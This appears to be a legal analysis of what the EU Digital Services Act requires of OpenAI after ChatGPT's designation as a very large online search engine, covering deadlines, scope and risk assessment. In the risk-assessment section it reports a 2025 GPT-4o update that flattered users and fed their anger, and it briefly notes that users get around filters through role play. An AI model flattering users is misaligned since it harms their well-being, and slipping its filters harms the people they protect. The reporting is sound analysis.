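# What the EU's Digital Services Act requires of OpenAI for ChatGPT by the end of 2026

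## The designation of ChatGPT and what falls due when

The Digital Services Act (DSA), formally Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, is the European Union's general law on the duties of online intermediaries, the companies that carry, store, spread or search for other people's information on the internet. It dates from 19 October 2022, and EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's database of legislation, lists it as in force. As a regulation, it binds companies directly, without national laws to put it into effect. It covers every provider that offers an intermediary service to people in the EU, wherever the provider is based, including OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT.

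On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (VLOSE). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive that status, as Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The designation is based on ChatGPT's size and the kind of service it is, and does not imply wrongdoing by OpenAI. It adds a second set of duties to those OpenAI already had and gives the company four months to prepare, a period that has not yet ended in early December 2026.

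### The tiers of the law

The DSA imposes more obligations on services that do more with other people's information, and further obligations on very large ones.

The most basic duties apply to all intermediaries. Article 3 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) lists three kinds. A "mere conduit" transmits information or gives access to a network, as an internet provider does. A "caching" service keeps temporary copies to make transmission more efficient. A "hosting" service stores information provided by users, at their request. All three must, among other things, name a contact point for the authorities and report publicly on their content moderation.

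Hosting services have further duties, mainly to let people report illegal content and to give reasons when they remove something. Online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces where outside traders sell, are hosting services that also spread stored information to the public at the user's request. A newspaper's website is not a platform merely because readers can comment under the articles, since the comments are a minor feature of another service. On top of the duties of hosting services, platforms must handle users' complaints about moderation and follow rules on advertising and on recommender systems, which automatically select or rank what a user sees.

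The top tier is for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Under Article 33, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces in full, the Commission must reset the threshold to 10 per cent of the EU's population whenever that population has changed by 5 per cent or more. The duties apply to a service only after the Commission adopts a decision designating it. A designated platform is called a very large online platform (VLOP).

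*ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) briefly lists what the top tier adds. Providers must assess and reduce their services' systemic risks, meaning harms to society at large, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections. They must pay for an independent audit every year, give approved researchers access to internal data, offer a recommendation option that does not rely on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person from personal data), keep a public archive of the advertisements they show, and report on content moderation twice a year. The law also requires them to set up an independent compliance function, give regulators data on request, and pay an annual fee towards the cost of their supervision.

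Search engines do not fit neatly into these layers, and the Digital Services Act defines them separately in Article 3(j). An online search engine is an intermediary service on which users can enter queries to "perform searches of, in principle, all websites", or of all websites in a particular language. The query may be on any subject and may be a keyword, a voice request, a phrase "or other input". The results may be "in any format in which information related to the requested content can be found".

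Much of this definition fits a chatbot well. A typed question is a query, and "any format" allows a written answer instead of a list of links. The "all websites" requirement was harder to meet when ChatGPT answered only from what its model had learned in training. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, recall that they argued for search engine status in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain access to the web. OpenAI has since built search fully into ChatGPT, and users can make it their browser's default search engine.

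The definition of a search engine begins with the term "intermediary service", which is hard to apply here. The law names only three kinds of intermediary service and does not place search engines under any of them. A chatbot that composes its own answers fits the category even less well, and how much of ChatGPT the duties cover is disputed.

Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator that supervises most services whose providers have their EU base there. The Commission leads the supervision of the very large services. OpenAI's EU base is OpenAI Ireland Limited in Dublin, so the coordinator for ChatGPT is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The European Commission's press release on the decision, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, states that the Commission will supervise ChatGPT in cooperation with the Irish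 regulator and now has powers to investigate how the service works, along with "any related system".

The Commission noted in the same release that the general duties of search engines already applied to ChatGPT. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the Commission had treated it that way since 2024, as had OpenAI in its transparency reports.

### From 11 million users to a designation

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly user numbers in the EU at least every six months. For a search engine, a user under Article 3(q) is someone who has entered a query and then seen indexed information on the service's interface. OpenAI therefore publishes a number for "ChatGPT search", its name for the web search features, and excludes people who only chat.

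OpenAI reported 11.2 million users for a six-month period in 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, a little under the threshold. In October 2025 it reported 120.4 million for the six months to 30 September, far above the threshold, as Kroet reported in *ChatGPT could face strictest set of EU rules*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the next day that an assessment had begun and said such analyses had to proceed case by case.

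By then ChatGPT search had more than two and a half times the users it needed for designation, so the open question was presumably whether ChatGPT was a search engine, the other half of the test. In October the Commission had also said that large AI models could come under the DSA as part of another service that it had already designated. In *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'*, Stieffatre quoted a Commission source who said that ChatGPT resembled a search engine because it can send a user to a website on request. The source added that the Commission would have reached a different conclusion if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as the chatbot Grok is part of X.

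The procedure took longer than planned. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told members of the European Parliament in writing on 2 February 2026 that she aimed to finish in the first quarter, but the quarter passed without a decision. At the end of July, Stan (2026) reported in *ChatGPT, Roblox set for the EU's strictest platform rules* that the Commission planned to act as soon as August. The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August, and at the same time designated the discussion site Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox as VLOPs. There are now 28 very large services.

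The Commission has publicly explained why it considers ChatGPT a search engine in one short paragraph. It describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to users' prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concludes that this makes it "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". The paragraph does not go through the parts of the definition in Article 3(j) or explain how the search features relate to the rest of the product.

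The Commission had an easier task with the numbers. Article 33(4) lets it use the provider's own published figures, figures it has requested, or any other information it holds. If it uses requested or other information, it must first give the provider ten working days to respond. Here the Commission relied on the companies' own declarations. The figure for ChatGPT was 159.1 million, which Search Engine Journal traced to OpenAI's report for the six months ending in March 2026. PPC Land (2026), a trade site on digital advertising, found the same number on the Commission's list of designated services, alongside 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Microsoft's Bing, the only two very large search engines before ChatGPT's designation. The Commission notes that publishing these counts does not mean it has approved the method behind them.

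OpenAI has reported once more since the decision, giving about 185.6 million users for the six months to 30 September 2026 on its help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Growth has slowed over the last three half-years, from nearly a tripling to 32 per cent and then about 17 per cent, but the count is now more than four times the threshold of 45 million. This matters for how long the designation will last, because the Commission must end it only if the count stays below the threshold for an unbroken year.

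### When the four months end

Accounts of OpenAI's deadline differed by more than a month. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026), a summary of the Commission's statement from the morning of 31 August, gave the end of November. PPC Land gave the end of December. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, and Vermeulen and Lemoine gave January 2027.

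Under Article 33(6), the additional duties apply "from four months after the notification to the provider concerned". The application date, when these duties start to bind, therefore depends on when the Commission notified OpenAI of its decision. The Commission could not have done so before it took the decision on 31 August, so the application date cannot be earlier than 31 December 2026. The end of November is wrong because it is only three months after the decision. The end of December is right if the Commission notified OpenAI on the day of the decision, but a notice in September would move the date to January 2027. The Commission's own wording, "four months, i.e. by January 2027", is compatible with both.

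The November date may have come from the Commission. MLex was summarising an official statement, and the Commission seems to have changed its press release during or after that day. PPC Land reported that the release named the Irish regulator for Reddit, and pointed out that this contradicted the Commission's own list of services. The current version names the Dutch regulator. The Commission may also have corrected an early mistake in the deadline, which would explain the discrepancy, but it has not confirmed this.

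The press release does not give the exact day of notification, and neither the Commission nor OpenAI appears to have published it elsewhere. The Commission must notify "without undue delay", so a gap of more than a few days would be surprising. The application date is therefore either 31 December 2026 or in early January 2027.

The same four-month period applies when a service loses its designation. The Commission ended the designation of the adult site Stripchat on 27 May 2025, and the site's additional duties lapsed four months later.

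### What falls due first

Only some obligations are due on the application date. The table gives the latest due dates under the legal text if OpenAI received its notice on 31 August 2026. A later notice would delay every date by about the same number of days.

| What falls due | Rule in the DSA | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties binding on the application date: a finished first risk assessment, measures against the risks found, an advertising repository, a search option without profiling, data access, a compliance function | Articles 33(6) and 34 to 41: four months after notification | 31 December 2026 |
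| First transparency report in the top tier | Article 42(1): within two months of the application date, then at least every six months | End of February 2027 |
| First audit report | Article 37(1): an audit at least once a year, with no separate date for the first | End of December 2027 |
| First publication of the risk assessment, together with the risk measures and the audit report | Article 42(4): within three months of receiving the audit report | End of March 2028 |

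The risk assessment is the largest piece of work due at the start. Providers must have carried it out by the application date, so OpenAI has to begin earlier. Article 35, which requires measures against the risks, sets no separate timetable and applies from the same date as the other obligations. Because the measures must fit the risks that the assessment identifies, OpenAI needs the findings some time before the end of the year to act on them by then.

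Other duties apply from the same day but may have no visible effect for a while. For example, OpenAI must be ready to give data to researchers, but it has to provide non-public data only after Coimisiún na Meán has approved the researchers and sent a reasoned request. The duty to keep an advertising repository is more immediate because ChatGPT began showing advertisements to some users in Europe in August 2026.

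The transparency report will be the first of these documents that the public can read. The general tier already requires OpenAI to publish such reports, but the top tier requires them every six months and adds user numbers for each member state.

The audit report date is the least certain in the table. Article 37 requires audits "at least once a year" but sets no deadline for the first report. The end of 2027 is an inference, because a provider without a completed audit a year after the application date would have trouble showing that it had met the yearly requirement. An earlier report is possible and would bring forward the publication date in the last row.

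OpenAI must finish its first risk assessment by the end of 2026, but it may lawfully withhold the results from the public until three months after the auditors report, so publication could be fifteen months away by then. Regulators will get the results sooner, because Article 42(4) requires OpenAI to send them to the Commission and the national coordinator "without undue delay upon completion". Both could have the first assessment in January 2027. A second will be due by the time the public sees the first, since the law requires a new assessment at least once a year.

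Once the duties apply, OpenAI must also carry out an assessment before it deploys any function likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks. Because OpenAI changes its product so often, this requirement could matter more than the yearly assessment, depending on how strictly the Commission reads "critical".

### Court challenges and preparations

A company can ask the General Court of the EU to annul its designation within two months of notification, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. For a notice of 31 August, the deadline was 10 November 2026, and a notice a few days later would have moved it to mid-November at the latest. No challenge by OpenAI has come to light, but one filed near the deadline may not be public yet, because the court publishes notices of new cases only some time after it receives them.

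The General Court has dismissed two earlier challenges. It ruled against the online fashion shop Zalando on 3 September 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-348/23*, 2025), and Zalando has appealed (Digital Policy Alert, *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*). It ruled against Amazon on 19 November 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23*, 2025), and a spokesperson said the company planned to appeal (European Newsroom, *Amazon is subject to stricter EU digital rules, court confirms*).

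Zalando's main argument would have been of little use to OpenAI. Zalando argued that only about 30 million people a month used the part of its site where outside traders sell, while the Commission counted more than 83 million for the whole site. It lost because it could not separate those users from its other visitors. How to count users is also disputed in several other cases, including Google's over its Shopping service (MLex, *Google says Shopping unit shouldn't be labelled very large online platform*, 2026). OpenAI already counts only its search users and is still far above the 45 million threshold. It would have had to challenge ChatGPT's classification as a search engine, a point that neither of the two judgments decides.

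Very little is public about OpenAI's preparations. The company has updated its DSA help page since the decision but has not mentioned the designation there. The page covers the general duties: a portal for authorities, a contact point for users, a form for reporting illegal content, and the new user count, which OpenAI says it calculated solely to comply with the DSA. The Commission does not appear to have commented on ChatGPT's preparations since the press release of 31 August.

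## Which parts of ChatGPT the duties cover

The Commission's decision names ChatGPT as a whole, but the user figure behind it counts only people who used ChatGPT search. Lawyers disagree about whether the top-tier duties also cover the rest of the product, where ChatGPT answers without searching the web. The text of the decision might settle this, but the Commission had not published it two days after the decision, according to *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* by Mast (2026), a German researcher on media regulation. The Commission does not appear to have published it since.

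### How search and chat mix

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write answers. It can answer from its training alone, or it can send a query to a search service and write an answer based on the results, usually with links. Users can ask for a search, and when they don't, ChatGPT determines whether to run one. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT runs a search for 46 per cent of prompts.

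One conversation can therefore contain both kinds of answer, and a single answer can combine information from web pages with what the model learned in training. Search-based answers also stay in the conversation, so later replies can draw on them without a new search.

In its DSA report for 2024, OpenAI described ChatGPT Search as "a tool made available within ChatGPT" and listed it separately from ChatGPT itself. OpenAI responded to the designation by saying that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA" and that it was preparing to meet the additional requirements, as quoted in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*. It is unclear from the statement whether OpenAI thinks those requirements also apply to chat.

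### The case for covering only search

On a narrow reading, the duties apply when ChatGPT searches but not when it only converses. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* cites a Politico report by Eliza Gkritsi and Pieter Haeck that the designation leaves the chatbot's conversations largely uncovered. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, shares that interpretation. She called ChatGPT "much more than a search engine" and complained that the law's strongest obligations miss risks such as emotional dependency and manipulative design.

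The definitions solidly support this reading. The DSA applies only to intermediary services, a limit repeated in recital 6. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. They guide its interpretation but are not binding.) The definition in Article 3(j) also requires a search of websites, and a model does not search websites when it answers from its training.

Lorente and Gardhouse reply that a trained model holds a compressed version of much of the web and retrieves facts from it much as a search engine does from an index. They argue that excluding such answers would put form over substance. This seems to stretch the text too far, because the definition refers to websites and the model usually cannot identify the page from which it learned a fact.

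Joan Barata, a visiting law professor at Católica University in Porto, wanted an even tighter limit. He argued in Jahangir's *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* (2025) that only some of ChatGPT's features are search in the strict sense. He also wanted to distinguish tools that only help with searching from "elaborated answers", even when those answers started from a search. That distinction would exclude much of ChatGPT search, and it has little support in the law, since Article 3(j) allows results in any format.

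Recital 119 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also counts against that distinction. It describes a chatbot that searches websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and generates "a single output that combines different sources of information". Such a chatbot can provide a search engine, but only "to the extent that" it performs searches. The recital covers the whole answer that follows a search, including the parts drawn from the model's existing knowledge. But when an answer involves no search, the recital supports Barata's main objection.

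The Commission designated Snapchat by name, but Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation was for the app's social networking component and not its messaging service. They cite the case to show that a designation need not separate a product's functions. The case arguably supports the narrow reading more, because naming the whole app did not bring private messages under the platform rules. Similarly, the Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 on the basis of 51.7 million users of Channels, its public broadcasting feature, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

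The comparison has limits. Recital 14 expressly excludes private messaging between people from the definition of a platform, but the DSA has no such exclusion for conversations with a chatbot. Snapchat's messages are also fairly easy to tell apart from its public content, whereas in ChatGPT the same model writes answers with and without a search, in the same window.

### The case for covering chat

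The better argument for wide coverage rests on Article 34(1), not on the definition of a search engine. The article requires a designated provider to assess the systemic risks that arise from the way people use its service, and from how the service "and its related systems", among them its algorithms, are designed or work. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system of ChatGPT search.

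The DSA does not define "related system", but Article 34(2) gives some guidance by listing what providers must take into account: recommender systems and other relevant algorithmic systems, content moderation, terms and conditions, the systems that select advertisements, and data practices. These all help to run or shape the designated service, as the language model clearly does when it determines whether to search, reads the results and writes the answer. Even on a narrow reading of the term, OpenAI would struggle to justify leaving the model out of its assessment.

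It is less clear whether OpenAI must also assess what the model does when users are not searching. Read literally, Article 34(1) covers risks from the functioning of the related system, so a harmful conversation would count even if ChatGPT never consulted a website. But on that reading, adding a popular search feature to a product that is not otherwise an intermediary service could bring the entire product under the risk rules, which would make the limits of the DSA's categories much less important. A court might prefer to include a related system only so far as it affects the designated service.

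Vermeulen and Lemoine also make a more modest fallback argument. Even if the chat function is not a related system, they argue, the assessment must still examine how the underlying model affects the information users receive, from its training data to how it ranks and cites sources. The assessment would then cover much of ChatGPT's design without treating every conversation as part of the search engine.

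The European Commission appears to want the option of interpreting the duties broadly, since it claims in its press release that it can investigate related systems. But that claim also covers Reddit and Roblox, and the Commission does not identify which systems are related to ChatGPT. A power to investigate a system is also different from a duty to assess it. The Commission could examine the model to understand how search works without requiring OpenAI to assess every use of the model.

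Recital 118 of the AI Act places models embedded in designated platforms and search engines under the DSA's risk management rules, in line with what the Commission said in October 2025. The Commission acted on this idea in January 2026, when it opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot on X, according to PPC Land. That case is less useful for deciding whether the duties cover all of ChatGPT, because Grok is part of a designated platform, whereas ChatGPT is a chatbot that includes search. The Commission would have to extend the duties from the search feature to the whole product.

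Covering only search also has a practical problem. If the duties depended on whether ChatGPT had run a search, OpenAI could shrink their scope by making the model search less often, which would probably make its answers about current events worse. An authority that wants the risk rules to work has good reason to avoid that.

On balance, the Act's text supports applying the duties to the model and to every answer that draws on a search. It is less clear whether they cover conversations with no connection to a search, and the Commission could defend including those only by reading "related systems" broadly.

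### Two questions about an election

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT who is standing in a local election and then whom to vote for. The Next Web uses much the same example to explain Politico's reporting.

ChatGPT will probably answer the question about candidates by searching the web and listing names with links. Both readings cover this answer. When assessing risks to elections, OpenAI would have to consider, for instance, whether such lists leave out candidates or rely on poor sources.

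It is harder to tell whether the duties cover the request for voting advice. ChatGPT might reply without another search, combining what the model learned about the parties in training with opinions the user has mentioned. Under the narrow reading, as Politico reports it, the duties may not cover that reply, even if it misstates a candidate's position. If ChatGPT does search again, the reply is covered. The same question could therefore be covered one day and not the next, without the user noticing any difference.

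Recital 119 of the AI Act suggests a way to cover more of this conversation without covering all chat. The voting advice may draw on the list of candidates that ChatGPT has just found, so it arguably combines search results with the model's existing knowledge. But this works only because the user asked about the candidates first. Someone who starts a new conversation by asking for voting advice and gets an answer from training alone has not used a search engine in any ordinary sense.

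If the chat function or the model is a related system in the full sense, OpenAI must assess the risks of the voting advice in all these cases. Lorente and Gardhouse reach the same result by treating answers the model gives from its training as a form of search. This matters because a chatbot that steers voters could do more damage to an election than one that gives an incomplete list of names.

### The platform label and liability for answers

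Joris van Hoboken, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Politico in 2025 that the Commission could limit the designation to search, or cover the full breadth of the model's capabilities by classifying ChatGPT as a platform or service (PYMNTS, *EU Wrestles With How To Apply the Digital Services Act to ChatGPT*, 2025). The Commission chose the search category but named the whole product in the designation, so the scope is still open.

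The choice of label could also affect OpenAI's liability. Article 6 exempts hosting services, including online platforms, from liability for illegal information that users store with them. The exemption applies if the host does not know about the information, or removes it quickly once it finds out. The Next Web argues that the platform label would have given OpenAI this protection, because it would have implied that ChatGPT's answers are other people's content.

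That overstates the effect of a designation, which determines what a provider must do about risks and transparency. The exemption covers only information that a user provided and that the service stores at the user's request. Recital 18 excludes information that comes from the provider itself. Designation as a platform might have given OpenAI another argument in court, but the model's answers would still not have counted as information provided by users.

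Lorente and Gardhouse discuss an argument by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and colleagues that a model's own output cannot qualify as hosted content, because users request the text but the model produces it. Hacker's group also relied on a 2011 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, under which a host can lose its exemption by giving up its neutral position, for example by promoting what users have posted. Writing content is a much deeper involvement than promoting it. Lorente and Gardhouse favour treating ChatGPT partly as a platform, but they accept that its outputs do not meet the definition of hosted content.

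If a user posts a ChatGPT answer on Reddit, Reddit is storing something a user provided and can claim the exemption. Sharing the conversation through a ChatGPT link is a harder case, because OpenAI stores it at the user's request but its own model wrote half of it. The exemption could plausibly protect OpenAI for the user's half. A passage that ChatGPT quotes word for word from a website is also someone else's content, but the website's owner did not ask OpenAI to store it. When the model summarises several such passages, it is difficult to say whether it is compiling other people's content or writing its own. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University considers that distinction the crux of the problem.

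The search label does not clearly protect OpenAI either. The DSA has exemptions for mere conduits, caching services and hosts, but none for search engines. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, had wanted to give search engines the same protection as caching services, as Lorente and Gardhouse note, but the final law left this out. A search engine provider must therefore show that its service fits one of the three existing exemptions. Without an exemption, OpenAI's liability for a false or defamatory answer depends on the ordinary liability rules, which are mostly national.

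### Which articles bind a search engine

The label more immediately affects which duties apply. Many of the DSA's best-known rules apply only to providers of online platforms, and designation as a very large search engine does not extend them to ChatGPT search. The table groups the main duties by the type of provider they cover.

| Articles | Main content | Providers named | Binding on ChatGPT search? |
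|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 15 | Contact points, clear terms and conditions, reports on content moderation | All intermediary services | Yes |
| 16 to 18 | A way to report illegal content, reasons for removals, alerts to the authorities about serious crimes | Hosting services | Disputed |
| 20 to 23 | Internal complaints, out-of-court settlement of disputes, priority for trusted flaggers, suspension of repeat offenders | Online platforms | No |
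| 24(2) | Publication of user numbers | Online platforms and search engines | Yes |
| 25 | Ban on deceptive interface design | Online platforms | No |
| 26 | Labels on advertisements, ban on advertising based on profiling with sensitive data | Online platforms | No |
| 27 | Explanation of how recommender systems work | Online platforms | No |
| 28 | Protection of minors, ban on showing them advertisements based on profiling | Online platforms | No |
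| 29 to 32 | Rules for marketplaces | Platforms where consumers buy from traders | No |
| 34 to 43 | The top-tier duties, including risk assessment, audits and an advertising repository | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes, from the application date |

Articles 26 and 28 do not name search engines, and they applied to Reddit and Roblox as platforms before the designation. PPC Land wrongly presents both articles as taking effect on designation, though it is right that the advertising repository in Article 39 does. *ChatGPT est désormais un moteur de recherche au sens du règlement européen* (Wery, 2026) also wrongly includes transparency about advertising and recommender systems among the basic duties of both platforms and search engines.

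The best argument that Article 27 also binds search engines comes from Article 38, which requires very large platforms and search engines to offer an option without profiling "in addition to the requirements set out in Article 27". But the phrase also makes sense if it refers only to the platforms. Where lawmakers wanted a rule in the platform chapter to cover search engines, they named them, as they did for user numbers in Article 24(2).

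The gap is most serious for minors. Article 28 requires platforms that children can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them, whatever a risk assessment finds. For ChatGPT search, the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks protect minors instead. If those duties cover only search, a teenager's growing dependence on the chatbot could fall outside both sets of rules. The AI Act may not fill the gap. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Politico that guidance under that law is "more focused on so-called existential risks than risks to fundamental rights".

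The consequences for advertising are smaller because EU consumer and e-commerce law already requires companies to make advertisements recognisable, and data protection law limits profiling. But without Article 26, OpenAI has no DSA duty to tell users of ChatGPT search, next to each advertisement, who paid for it and why they are seeing it.

### Reporting forms and custom GPTs

Article 16 requires hosting services to let people report illegal content, and OpenAI provides a form for this. OpenAI says on its DSA page that it may remove or restrict content after a report. The form does not show that ChatGPT search is a hosting service, because OpenAI has other reasons to provide the form. OpenAI's 2024 report also lists a message board for developers and a store for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users build with their own instructions and files.

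Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines are also hosting services, because they store users' queries to improve and personalise results. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) makes a similar argument about the feedback that ChatGPT stores. Both are plausible readings of "storage", but they fit the purpose of Article 16 poorly. People use a reporting form to complain about material they have come across, and they would rarely come across a stranger's stored query. Even if the argument succeeded, it would add only the duties in Articles 16 to 18. The further duties on online platforms apply only to hosting services that also spread users' information to the public at their request.

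Custom GPTs come much closer to meeting that definition. Once their makers publish them, any registered user can find and open them. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that they make ChatGPT partly a platform. In their view, ordinary prompts do not, and conversations shared by link do not either, because ChatGPT has no public directory of them. OpenAI could answer that the GPT Store is a minor feature of a larger service, like the reader comments on a newspaper's website. Recital 13 allows an exception for such a feature only if it cannot be used without the main service "for objective technical reasons" and is not a way to avoid the platform rules.

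If the store is a platform, Articles 20 to 28, including the rules on protecting minors, already apply to it because they do not depend on a designation. The top-tier platform duties would apply only if the store, counted separately, had at least 45 million users and the Commission issued a new decision. Lorente and Gardhouse found no precise user figure for custom GPTs.

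## Assessing systemic risks

Article 34 of the DSA lists four groups of harm that every risk assessment must include, though the DSA does not define "systemic risk". The provider has to work out how much its own service contributes to each group.

The first group of systemic risks is the dissemination of illegal content. The second is negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, freedom of expression, media pluralism, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection. The third is negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security. The fourth covers gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and serious harm to a person's physical or mental well-being. For the last three groups, OpenAI must assess foreseeable effects as well as actual ones.

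For each risk the provider must then look for causes. The text adopted by the European Parliament and Council names five places to look, which translate to ChatGPT roughly as follows:

| Factor in Article 34(2) | What it plausibly means in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Recommender systems and other algorithmic systems | The language model, the choice of when to search, and the selection and ranking of sources |
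| Content moderation | Refusals, and filters on prompts and answers |
| Terms and conditions, and their enforcement | OpenAI's usage policies and account bans |
| Systems for selecting and presenting advertisements | The advertisements shown with answers |
| Data practices | Memory of earlier conversations, and the use of conversations for training |

The assessment must also cover deliberate manipulation of the service and any regional or linguistic differences. Manipulation can come from users who try to get around ChatGPT's restrictions, or from outsiders who publish web pages for it to find. Lorente and Gardhouse note growing evidence that website owners tailor their pages to ChatGPT as they once did to Google. Researchers have begun to measure how well this works in politics, for example in *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026).

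Finally, the provider weighs each risk by severity and probability. Recital 79 suggests considering how many people the harm could affect, whether it is irreversible and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. The law sets no scale or formula. Recital 90 says providers should, where appropriate, consult affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

OpenAI must keep the supporting documents of each yearly assessment for at least three years and give them to the Commission or the Irish regulator on request. According to recital 85, these documents include underlying data and data on the testing of algorithms. This could be difficult for OpenAI because it often replaces its models. The DSA does not explicitly require it to keep an old model running, but nobody could check a two-year-old test result without the exact prompts, answers and model version.

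### When a new feature needs its own assessment

In April 2024, in a case against TikTok, the Commission invoked the duty to assess "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" before deploying them. TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction before it launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app rewarded users with points for watching videos. The company withdrew the rewards programme from the EU, and that August the Commission made the withdrawal legally binding.

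TikTok Lite was an easy case because the rewards were a distinct new feature. A new model in ChatGPT may change every answer without changing the interface. I would not expect the Commission to accept a reading of "functionalities" that excludes new models, even though the literal wording might allow it, because that reading would exempt the changes that matter most.

The word "likely" means that OpenAI has to judge the impact before launch, which in practice requires a quick check of every release. OpenAI could run a fixed set of tests, such as election questions in every EU language and simulated conversations with users in crisis, and carry out a full assessment whenever the results shift by more than a set margin. The DSA does not prescribe this method. Few releases would need the full assessment, but a feature that lets ChatGPT remember a user's worries from month to month probably would.

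Small updates are harder to handle. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not tested specifically for this before release. Hardly anyone would have called the update critical beforehand, yet it was directly relevant to mental well-being, one of the listed risks.

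OpenAI did not have to assess the risks of advertising in ChatGPT before introducing it in Europe, because the duties did not yet apply. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the first yearly assessment should still cover it.

### Illegal content

ChatGPT writes a new answer for each user, so its illegal content doesn't spread through followers and reposts as it does on a social network. Lorente and Gardhouse still consider the risk comparable, because the model can produce illegal material on demand and adapt it to what the user understands. Their examples are instructions for fraud, hate speech requested as satire, and guidance on finding prohibited goods. OpenAI's filters are meant to stop such answers, but users still get around them with role play or indirect wording.

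Article 34 refers to "dissemination" without adding "to the public", the phrase the DSA uses elsewhere when it means a potentially unlimited audience. OpenAI could argue that answering one person is not dissemination, but this difference in wording weakens that argument. What counts as illegal content under the DSA also does not depend on who wrote it.

A more specific problem with search is content from Russian state media under EU sanctions. The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders found chatbots serving such content, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). Two months earlier, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported a similar problem.

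A test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, was more favourable to chatbots. They put false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia to chatbots and search engines. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The findings are compatible, because the sanctions apply to an outlet whether or not a particular story is true. OpenAI would need to measure separately how often sanctioned sites appear among ChatGPT's sources and how often its answers are false.

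### News, publishers and fundamental rights

Freedom of information suffers if a service that people trust gets the news wrong. The most extensive test is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, carried it out with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising.

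Forty-five per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem. ChatGPT's rate was 36 per cent, below the average because Gemini's 76 per cent raised it. Poor sourcing was the most common fault, affecting 24 per cent of ChatGPT's answers. Some cited a source that did not support the claim, for example, and others cited no source. The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories and almost never declined to answer.

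These numbers should be read with caution because the prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the journalists were judging how a competitor for their audience had handled that material. The models have also changed since. On the BBC's questions alone, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51 per cent in an earlier round to 37 per cent in this one.

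*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a newer study by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports less serious problems. The charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the most sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, or gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Confusing one place's rules with another's could be more common in the EU, which has 27 national legal systems.

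More people are now exposed to such errors. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news, up from 7 per cent in the 2025 edition.

Media pluralism, which Article 34 names, depends on publishers being able to reach readers. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI must therefore assess how ChatGPT's choice and citation of sources affects publishers' visibility. ChatGPT sent news sites 25 million visits between January and May 2025, up from 1 million a year earlier, according to figures cited by Lorente and Gardhouse. Publishers may not have gained overall, however, because people may read an answer instead of visiting a site. Reeves (2026) reported in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four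 ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

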